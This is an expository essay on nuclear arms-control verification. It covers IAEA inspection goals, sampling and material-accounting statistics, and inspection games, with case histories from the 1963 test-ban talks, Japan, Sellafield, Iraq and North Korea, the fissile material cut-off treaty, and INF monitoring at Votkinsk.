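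In 2001 the IAEA's rule was that detection time should roughly match conversion time. This rule was already looser than the condition above, because it left no time to respond. For used fuel and low enriched uranium, the agency's detection goal matched only the longest estimate of conversion time. For metal, the goal was three or four times the conversion time, so a well-prepared government could have the parts of a bomb ready about three weeks before the agency aimed to detect the theft.

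The goals look more adequate if the country has no secret workshop, because it then cannot convert the material so quickly. The IAEA accepted longer goals in countries where it had concluded that there was nothing undeclared. This is sensible, but the inspection schedule at known plants then depends on a judgement about whether unknown ones exist, and making that judgement is the harder part of verification.

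The 2022 glossary, the first new edition since 2001 according to the IAEA, keeps the same significant quantities and conversion times and still ties inspection frequency to timeliness goals. But planners now design a separate approach for each country. They identify plausible routes by which the country could acquire material for a bomb, then set targets along those routes, such as a required chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. Detection time is now an estimate of how long inspectors have to notice a step on such a route.

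For the most dangerous materials, periodic inspection becomes continuous as it grows more frequent. The standard agreement allows at most 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor or sealed store. At a plant with more than a small amount of plutonium, or of uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is at least 450 inspector-days, enough to have an inspector there every day of the year. The IAEA accepts that the inspection effort planned for plants with large amounts of these materials may in practice allow continuous inspection.

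### How much cheating is too much?

Inspectors also have to decide how large a loss they are trying to catch. The American technical paper of 1946, which the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy quoted four years later, set the smallest violation that mattered at one secret bomb a year, or five in total over any period. It reasoned that a country that needed ten years of successful evasion to build each bomb would not gain an overwhelming advantage, but that one bomb a year would be a definite danger and five or more a year would be disastrous. The paper called its assumption arbitrary, and the later UN documents gave no such figure.

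The total matters because a country can cheat slowly. A country that builds one bomb every two years stays below the annual rate but has five after a decade. A verifier who starts a new count each year could miss this, so verifiers have to carry small discrepancies over from year to year.

The IAEA's traditional goal for a single plant is close to the annual figure. Inspectors try to do enough to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing between two physical stocktakings, which are usually about a year apart. But the 1946 figure covered all secret production, while the IAEA set its goal for each plant separately. If ten plants each lost nine-tenths of a significant quantity, the country would have enough for nine bombs even though no plant had lost a full significant quantity. The agency partly guards against this by co-ordinating checks across a country and adding up unexplained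 differences over several periods. Inspectors may well also notice a loss smaller than the one they planned for.

The importance of a given number of bombs also varies. In 1946, when the United States had only a handful, five secret bombs would have made another country a serious rival. Forty years later, five more would have added almost nothing to either superpower's arsenal, but five would still have transformed the position of a country that had promised to have none.

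### Checking a sample

Frequent visits would be very expensive if inspectors had to measure everything each time. They can measure a sample instead if the government declares every container and its contents. The declaration fixes the number of items to sample from and gives inspectors a figure to compare with each measurement. The government must commit to these figures before it knows which containers the inspectors will choose.

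Suppose a government declares N items and has falsified d of them. If inspectors check n items at random, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up. To find d, planners divide the amount they are worried about by the average amount in one item. For example, a store might have 1,000 containers with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each. A government that wanted 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, would have to empty ten of them. If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten, then

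n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 259.

Inspectors who check about a quarter of the store have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. They need to check only 67 containers for a 50 per cent chance, or 23 for a 20 per cent chance.

Inspectors must check a larger sample when each container holds more material. If one container holds 8 kilograms, the government has to empty only one, and the inspectors must check 950 of the 1,000 to have the same 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The sample also grows with the legal stock. With 10,000 of the smaller containers, the government still has to empty only ten, but the inspectors must check 2,589. A quota therefore reduces the number of containers they must check at each periodic inspection, as well as limiting breakout.

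A government might take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers instead of emptying ten. The inspectors would then be much more likely to pick an affected container, and a sample of 30 would be enough if their instruments could reliably detect the small shortfall. But a quick test that only shows whether plutonium is present would miss it. The IAEA therefore divides its samples between quick tests of many items and precise measurements of a few.

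Inspectors could open all 1,000 declared containers and still learn nothing about an undeclared site, because its containers are not on the list they choose from.

### When does the risk of detection deter?

A government may obey an agreement even if inspectors would miss some violations, as long as the risk of detection is high enough. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes these as models of an inspector and another party that may have an interest in breaking a legal obligation. Ideally, the analysis produces an inspection scheme that makes obeying the better choice.

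The simplest version needs only three quantities. Let G be what the government gains from successful cheating, P what it loses if inspectors catch it in time, and q the chance that they do. If obeying is worth zero, cheating is worth on average

(1 − q)G − qP,

which is negative when q is greater than G/(G + P). With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 6, inspectors need more than a 40 per cent chance of catching the violation. If a well-timed visit exposes it only 80 per cent of the time, inspectors have to be there for more than half of all attempts. Detection after the bomb is finished counts as a success for the government, which is why the interval between visits matters here too.

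Inspectors benefit from announcing their policy. If each side has to guess what the other will do, no fixed plan is stable. A government that expects a visit obeys, inspectors who expect obedience don't visit, and a government that expects no visit cheats. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the example, inspectors could promise to choose their visits at random so that any attempt to cheat has a 41 per cent chance of detection. A government that cheated would then lose 0.1 on average, so it would have no reason to try if it believed the promise.

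The inspectors should publish the odds but keep the dates secret. In many of these games, as in von Stengel (2014), the inspector has limited resources. Suppose inspectors can visit in only four months of the year, and a forbidden enrichment run takes two months and leaves no trace afterwards. If they always come in January, April, July and October, the government can use February and March and never face a visit. If they choose the four months by lot, the chance of at least one visit during any given two months is

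1 − (8/12 × 7/11) ≈ 0.58,

which is above the 40 per cent needed. The inspectors make the same number of visits but change the government's best choice.

Random dates, however, could put all four visits in consecutive months and leave the plant uninspected for the other eight. If the government has permanently removed material, regular visits are better because they guarantee that inspectors will return within three months. The IAEA supplements its scheduled visits with unannounced ones. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for signs of higher enrichment. At some fuel factories, operators send their production data to an electronic mailbox almost as they record them, and inspectors arrive on random dates to compare the data with what they find there.

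False alarms weaken deterrence because they make obeying less attractive. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) model inspections over time with false alarms. They find that announcing the inspection procedure still leads the inspected party to obey, under assumptions they call reasonable. In the example above, if an innocent government has a 5 per cent chance of suffering the full penalty by mistake, the required chance of detecting a guilty one rises from 40 to 43 per cent. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of around 1 per cent in its statistical tests, partly to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate.

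Deterrence fails when a single successful violation is decisive. If the penalty stays at 6 but success is worth 594, inspectors need more than a 99 per cent chance of catching a violation to deter it. The penalty may also shrink, because a government with a finished bomb can threaten anyone who tries to punish it, and one that expects to lose a war may have little to fear from punishment.

Deterrence is much easier if the government has to avoid detection repeatedly. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting each secret bomb in time, independently of the others. The government then has a 1 in 2 chance of building one bomb without being caught in time, but only a 1 in 32 chance of building five. The 1946 paper's judgement that a single bomb would not be decisive therefore greatly lowered the detection rate that inspectors needed to achieve.

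Nobody can measure G or P for a real government, and its leaders may disagree about both. The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable". Inspection games are more useful for comparing schedules than for working out how many inspections governments need.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on such a number as they negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant seismometers could pick up an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

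According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had lowered its figure to seven a year, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

Better instruments help explain why the Americans could ask for less inspection. In 1962 the United States clearly detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away. TIME reported that President Kennedy would probably demand fewer inspections and fewer foreign-manned monitoring stations. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, reportedly favoured having no stations on Soviet soil and relying on distant instruments and visits to suspicious sites.

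Suppose that each year 100 tremors in the Soviet Union cannot be identified from instrument readings, and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, three visits give them a 3 per cent chance of going to the right place, and seven give them a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments reduce the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent. In practice, inspectors would improve their odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they would still have to find evidence at the site.

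The chance of detection could be calculated from the number of visits, but how high it had to be depended on how the penalty for being caught compared with the gain from testing. With the 100 tremors, three visits gave a 3 per cent chance, which would deter a test only if the penalty were more than 32 times the gain. Seven visits gave a 7 per cent chance, for which the penalty had to be more than 13 times the gain. An American who thought exposure would humiliate the Soviet government could reasonably accept three visits, while one who thought the Soviets would dismiss the accusation could reasonably reject seven.

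The Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's collection of diplomatic records. Wiesner told the president about a possible fall-back of five or six inspections. His *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* adds that there was no evidence the Soviet Union would accept it. He thought that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, might not want a ban, might be bargaining hard, or might be unable to go above three for internal political reasons. If Khrushchev did want a ban, Wiesner hoped to find a formula that used the unusual concentration of earthquakes in parts of the Soviet Union. Such a formula could have made sense because an unexplained tremor is more suspicious where earthquakes are rare.

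The Soviet side denied that inspections were technically necessary. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* contains an American official's account of a conversation with the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov. Kuznetsov denied that the number of inspections had a scientific basis and said national instruments could detect and identify every nuclear event. He also read out a memorandum in which Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three inspections, by invitation. If Kuznetsov was right about the instruments, even those inspections were unnecessary, so the offer was presumably a political concession.

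The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few. That is a fair objection to calling seven safe and three worthless. But it doesn't show that three were enough, because the Americans may have accepted more risk than they liked in order to get a treaty.

An article in War on the Rocks describes both figures as political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept. Inspections could reassure the Americans but also give them opportunities to spy. The article notes that the parties still disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so compromising on five might not have produced an agreement.

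The Western governments also worried that a ban without strict enough controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties, according to ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow on 15 July, and their governments signed a treaty 21 days later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

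## How well have national accounts and periodic inspection worked for fissile material?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect two years later. It brought most of the world under periodic inspection of nationally run plants, a system much like the one the Soviet Union had offered in 1947. A country that joins without nuclear weapons keeps its own accounts of its civil nuclear material, reports them to the IAEA and lets the agency check them independently. Since the treaty sets no general quota, a government can lawfully build up enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs as long as it doesn't make any bombs. It can also leave the treaty on three months' notice, and its inspection agreement ends when it leaves.

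Under Article III, these countries accept inspection "with a view to preventing diversion" (quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*). Under the standard agreement, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), inspectors have the more modest aim of detecting the diversion of significant quantities in time and deterring it through the risk of early detection. The Western experts had asked inspectors to prevent diversion in 1948, but by 1972 governments no longer did.

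### Keeping the books and checking them

A government's accounts begin once uranium or thorium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they leave out mining and ore processing. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure every transfer in or out and take stock of what is inside. They record the weight and composition of each batch and the date it moved. The IAEA uses the government's reports to assemble its own inventory for the whole country, and twice a year it sends the government a statement of the amount on record for each area.

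Inspectors can measure material themselves, check the calibration of a plant's instruments, take duplicate samples and put seals on containers. But under the IAEA agreement they must make full use of the national accounting system and avoid repeating its work, and a country with an effective system can expect less inspection. This saves money, and good accounts make losses easier to see, but a government that is cheating can also keep orderly accounts.

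Governments kept some control over the inspectors too. They can reject inspectors the agency proposes, and they can send escorts. Inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff. On routine visits they may enter only the "strategic points" the agency and the government agreed in advance. The drafters wanted to protect industrial secrets and avoid hampering civil industry, but the restriction to strategic points turned out to matter a great deal in Iraq.

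If a country's accounts don't add up, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report the country to the UN Security Council after finding that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The agency does not have to prove that the government is building a bomb. Before reporting a country, the board must give its government every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, which can take a long time.

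### Striking a balance at a plutonium plant

At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the staff compare the books with what they measure after cleaning out the equipment as far as they can. The books count measured waste among the shipments. The gap between the two figures is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

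For example, a plant might start the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receive 8,000, ship 7,950 and have 520 left at the end. Then

MUF = 500 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 520 = 30 kilograms.

A positive figure here means an apparent loss. (Britain uses the opposite sign, as a minister explained to Parliament in Hansard (1994), adding that the figure is not normally evidence of a real loss or gain.)

Thirty kilograms is nearly four significant quantities, but it may be nothing more than measurement error. If the standard error is 1 per cent of the plutonium handled, the uncertainty is

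0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kilograms,

or ten times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Even if nobody took anything, the books would be out by more than 80 kilograms, in one direction or the other, in about one year in three.

Inspectors therefore have to choose a threshold above which they will treat a loss as suspicious. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, they would set it at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. If someone then took 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

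(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 263 kilograms,

which is about 33 significant quantities.

Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, writes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) that the IAEA once used the same formula to define how much accounting could be expected to detect. He reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a figure of 246 kilograms for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which had not yet opened. The agency later dropped the standard. Some people saw this as an attempt to demand more of accounting, but Lyman thinks it may also have hidden how little accounting could do.

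His criticism applies mainly to plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. A power reactor holds it inside numbered fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. Even where the accounts could miss a loss of 263 kilograms, a thief could not necessarily remove that much easily, because the standard agreement also provides for seals and surveillance. A manager who wanted to steal plutonium would have to evade these as well as the accounts. But if inspectors rely on cameras because the accounts are too imprecise, a broken camera or an unwatched pipe becomes much more serious.

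### Where the missing plutonium went

Several plants have reported large amounts of unaccounted-for plutonium. Lyman's cases show how long it can take to rule out theft, though he does not claim that any occurred.

At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator's instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, so even if all 69 kilograms were stuck inside the equipment, the measurement could be wrong by about 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work cabinets, but the operator refused until a private American group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November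 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

Part of the problem at the reprocessing plant in the same town was that nobody knew exactly how much plutonium arrived in the used fuel. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a used fuel assembly without dissolving it, so reactor operators calculate how much should be there. In 1980 GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, put the uncertainty of such estimates at about 10 per cent and warned that large plants might lose significant quantities to diversion without noticing. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the Tokai plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over its lifetime than the estimated amount reactor operators had sent. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms of the difference to liquid waste, 12 to pieces of metal fuel cladding and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that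 anyone could know these figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste is especially hard to measure.

Britain's Sellafield site reported 29.6 kilograms of plutonium as "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in February 2005. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*, the UK Atomic Energy Authority called the amount "within international standards" and said there was no evidence of a real loss. Both statements may have been true, but the first is not very reassuring, because the standards allow for an error equal to several bombs' worth of plutonium.

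### Balancing the books every week

A plant can reduce its uncertainty by balancing its material accounts more often. If the 8,000 kilograms arrive evenly through the year, the plant handles about 154 kilograms a week, and a 1 per cent error is only about 1.5 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms in a single week would almost certainly trigger an alarm. Miller calculated in 1990 that weekly stocktaking could detect a sudden theft of that size at a large plant.

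Cleaning out a large plant, measuring its stock and resolving discrepancies takes about a week, so in near-real-time accounting the staff instead estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant keeps running. These estimates introduce errors. An overestimate of 3 kilograms on Friday hides a loss of 3 kilograms that week and makes the same amount seem to disappear the next. Inspectors therefore have to look for patterns over many weeks. If they reacted to each weekly result, 52 tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would give them two or three false alarms a year at a plant where no plutonium had been diverted.

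Slow theft is still hard to see. Someone who takes 8 kilograms over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, since they partly cancel out. The uncertainty for the year is then

1.5 × √52 ≈ 11 kilograms

instead of 80. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent high every week, the errors all point the same way and still add up to 80 kilograms. More frequent accounts do little about this kind of error unless someone recalibrates the instrument.

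In 2001 the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, also at Sellafield, joined officials from Euratom, the European inspectorate, in describing the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the tanks used for accounting later began to leak, and nobody noticed for eight months. About 190 kilograms of plutonium in solution escaped. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department found a suspicious difference between the expected and measured amounts, and staff confirmed the leak a month later.

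The accountants noticed the loss before the safety instruments, some of which were broken, gave any warning. But nearly 24 significant quantities had leaked, and the official goal was to detect the loss of one within a month. Lyman points out that Euratom's inspectors, who had independent access to the plant's data and ran their own statistical tests, apparently did no better. The leak should have been easier to find than a theft, since nobody was trying to conceal it.

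Lyman also suggested that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports did after the September 2001 attacks. The comparison is weak, because a passenger who sets off a detector loses a few minutes, while a false alarm at a plutonium plant may stop production and cast suspicion on a government. His other complaint, that discrepancies go unresolved for years, is harder to answer. A more sensitive alarm would help little if the operator could still refuse to open the equipment.

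### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later accepted inspection of all its civil nuclear material. In the 1980s inspectors usually visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium. They also irradiated undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium from it.

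The main enrichment project used powerful magnets to bend beams of uranium ions, so that the lighter uranium-235 landed in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then largely abandoned it because it took so much electricity, so few foreign experts were looking for it. Iraq had installed some of the equipment in a large plant at Tarmiya, was building a second plant elsewhere, and was also working on centrifuges and a bomb design. It had made only small amounts of enriched uranium when war began in January 1991. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at one site as trucks drove away with the magnets, but the inspectors uncovered the programme within months, with help from a defector and American intelligence.

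The IAEA later acknowledged that Iraq's programme had grown "despite an existing comprehensive safeguards agreement". On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed strategic points, which did not include most of the buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had its own uranium mine, which routine inspection did not cover. Under the usual arrangements, a government did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant without telling the agency. Foreign companies sold Iraq specialised equipment, but no rule required their governments to inform the agency.

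However, the failure was partly due to habit. The 1972 agreement already allowed special inspections, but the agency had never used one to look for a secret plant, and other governments had not given it enough intelligence to justify a search.

Iraq also came close to testing whether periodic visits could stop a breakout. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, its government secretly planned to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel and use it in a bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found it all there. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had removed any uranium from the fuel, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995. The inspection schedule was not much of an obstacle, because visits were about six months apart and Iraq might have extracted the uranium between two of them. It is doubtful, though, that its scientists could have made a working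 bomb that quickly.

### What inspectors caught in North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until 1992. In its first declaration, that May, it reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory to collect tiny particles.

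The particles allowed them to check the date. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. The proportion of plutonium-241 that has decayed t years after separation is

1 − 2^(−t/14.3),

or about 5 per cent after one year, 9 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one operation, all the particles should have had the same age. The IAEA found several ages instead, which pointed to at least three operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also failed to match the waste that North Korea presented as coming from the same operation.

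This was a success for independent checking. The declared 90 grams were there, so weighing them would have revealed no problem. North Korea had also given a date and said there was a single operation, which gave inspectors a specific claim they could disprove.

The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites, identified partly from American satellite photographs, where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors had done much of what could be expected of them, but they could not make North Korea open the sites, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

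Inspectors had a much easier task in South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The government opened its records and former weapons sites, and the IAEA compared years of plant operation with the highly enriched uranium that remained. Some uncertainty remained about past production, but the agency found no indication that the declared stock was incomplete. Inspectors can evidently check a weapons programme that has ended fairly well if the government helps.

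### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA began requiring earlier information about new plants, and its board reaffirmed the agency's right to conduct special inspections. Other changes needed new legal authority, which the board provided for in the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

Besides its nuclear material, a country that accepts the protocol declares its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, and exports of specialised equipment. It also describes every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can normally visit these places at 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site, they can ask to enter another building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can take swipe samples, which may contain traces of past work even after a government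 has removed the equipment. The host government can restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets.

With these powers, inspectors might well have asked about the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have had more trouble finding a plant in an unrelated factory, because the protocol does not let them search a country at random. According to Lyman, even the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the extra authority would not ensure that inspectors found every secret site.

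In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea reported that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. It also admitted to a plutonium experiment from the early 1980s. Neither produced anything close to a significant quantity, but the protocol's wider reporting requirements had revealed work that the ordinary accounts had missed. In Syria, which had not accepted the protocol, the agency learned of a suspected reactor only after Israel bombed the building in 2007.

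According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 countries with inspection agreements also had a protocol in force by 30 June 2025. In its report for 2025, the agency reached its stronger conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for only 75 countries, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That number was unchanged from a year earlier, while the number of countries under evaluation had risen from 61 to 63. War can also disrupt inspections. The European Union noted that the agency had again been unable to reach the stronger conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, though inspectors saw no sign of a weapons programme there.

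None of the best-known secret programmes was discovered in a country that had already received this stronger conclusion. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the protocol is voluntary and a government with something to hide can decline it. Most of the 75 countries would probably have kept their promises anyway. The process can also be slow, even when the agency has evidence. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency still had no credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at three Iranian sites, which it linked to a programme that had lasted until the early 2000s.

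### A treaty to stop making the material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Some of these countries have stopped production voluntarily.

On 21 January 1964, the United States proposed a verified halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, with the IAEA doing most of the checking (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, *Arms Control Agreements*, 1968). Countries could still have produced material for peaceful purposes. Wainhouse and colleagues considered the halt harder to verify than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a ban on production for weapons, with effective international verification. Two years later, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva,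 which takes decisions by consensus, agreed on terms for negotiating a fissile material cut-off treaty.

Governments have disagreed about how much inspectors should cover. In a focused system, inspectors would watch enrichment and reprocessing plants, follow the material those plants produced after the treaty took effect, and look for secret plants. This makes sense because new bomb material normally has to come from enrichment or reprocessing. A broad system would also cover reactors, fuel factories and stores, as inspections already do in countries without nuclear weapons. It would cost more, but inspectors would be more likely to notice used fuel or uranium on its way to a secret plant, and the burdens on countries with and without nuclear weapons would be more equal.

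Under either system, a secret plant would be harder to identify in a country that already has nuclear weapons. A single particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation in a country that has promised never to make it, but at an old American or Russian weapons site, the particle may be decades old and legal. Inspectors would have to show that it was made after the ban, perhaps with a dating method like the one they used in North Korea. Some submarines also run on highly enriched uranium. A treaty that allowed production for naval fuel would need a way to keep the uranium out of bombs without revealing the design of the reactors.

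Existing stocks have divided governments even more. Countries that want the treaty to cover these stocks often call it a Fissile Material Treaty, omitting "cut-off", according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*. A ban on production alone would set everyone's quota for new material at zero but let each country keep what it already had. Pakistan objects that this would make India's advantage permanent. Countries with large stocks are reluctant to give them up, and inspectors would struggle to verify decades of past production.

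In July 2004 the George W. Bush administration announced that the United States still wanted a cut-off treaty but no longer considered effective verification realistic. It argued that even inspections thorough enough to be useful would endanger military secrets and cost too much, and would still not give reliable assurance of compliance. Two years later it presented a draft treaty with no international inspectors, under which each government would have used its own intelligence to monitor the others.

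Supporters of verification replied that the IAEA already inspected enrichment and reprocessing plants in countries without nuclear weapons. Many plants that had made material for weapons were closed, and closed plants are much easier to inspect than working ones. Governments could also let inspectors take samples without showing them secret equipment. Without international inspection, countries with few satellites or spies would have to rely on what countries with many told them.

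The experience at Tokai and Thorp supports the American argument about assurance. But that argument concerned countries that already had nuclear weapons, for which the loss of 8 kilograms may be the wrong test. If accounts could reliably reveal only losses of at least 263 kilograms a year, a government might secretly make about 30 bombs a year. Verification that missed them could still be adequate between the United States and Russia, which have thousands of warheads each, but not between India and Pakistan. The difficulty of finding secret plants is a stronger reason for doubt, but dropping inspectors altogether makes those plants even harder to find.

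President Obama renewed US support for a verified treaty in 2009. That May the Conference on Disarmament adopted a programme that included negotiations, but Pakistan then stopped it from going ahead. NTI reports that negotiations had still not begun in 2026. At the conference that year, the American representative complained that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing material for weapons, according to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research centre.

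The treaty still has organised support. Its advocates held a ministerial meeting at the United Nations in September 2025. Eighteen countries and the European Union sponsored *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (United Nations), a working paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain was the only one of the five nuclear powers to sign it in its own name. The review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the war in Iran and the five powers' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

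## What has continuous monitoring added where treaties allowed it?

Ordinary nuclear inspections often leave weeks or months between visits. Three other agreements with numerical limits show what inspectors learn by staying longer or visiting less often. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in each other's country. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted cameras, electronic seals and daily visits. In the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia gave up resident inspectors and relied on data, notifications and short visits. The INF and New START treaties limited finished weapons rather than the material for making them, but counting missiles raises many of the same problems.

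### At the factory gate

The INF Treaty set a quota of zero for American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both countries had three years to destroy the ones they had, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987).

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked much alike, and satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed railcar. The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union could keep the same number at a plant in Magna, Utah, as Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains. That plant had made rocket motors for the banned American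 Pershing II missile.

On their first day at Votkinsk, American inspectors began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watching every road vehicle and railcar that left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes inspectors always working in pairs, in round-the-clock shifts, with Soviet escorts present whenever they took measurements. The inspectors could not enter the assembly halls. They let vehicles too small for a banned missile go, measured larger loads and looked inside a few missile canisters each year. From 1990 they also had CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railcars that, according to the federation, showed whether the missile inside was banned.

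If inspectors watch the only opening in a plant's fence and check everything large enough to hold an SS-20, they can conclude that none has left, without knowing what the workers are doing inside. Thirty inspectors were enough at Votkinsk, a tenth of the number that the American consultants of 1946 had cited for one enrichment plant. This was largely because an SS-20 was about 16 metres long, while 8 kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a coffee mug.

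The inspectors at the gate learned nothing about other factories. The treaty also allowed short-notice visits to listed missile sites, but not searches of unlisted ones. The United States had originally wanted to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. It dropped the demand in 1987, partly because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. Still, the inspectors made cheating more expensive, since a government that wanted new SS-20s would have had to equip another assembly plant and keep it secret.

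In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready, and a missile left Votkinsk by train during the dispute. Lifflander (2015) calls its departure a rare low point in the treaty's history. The inspectors could not stop the train, but they knew about the problem at once, so their governments could discuss it immediately. Officials then agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns and kept the machine effective. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans had it running by the end of the month.

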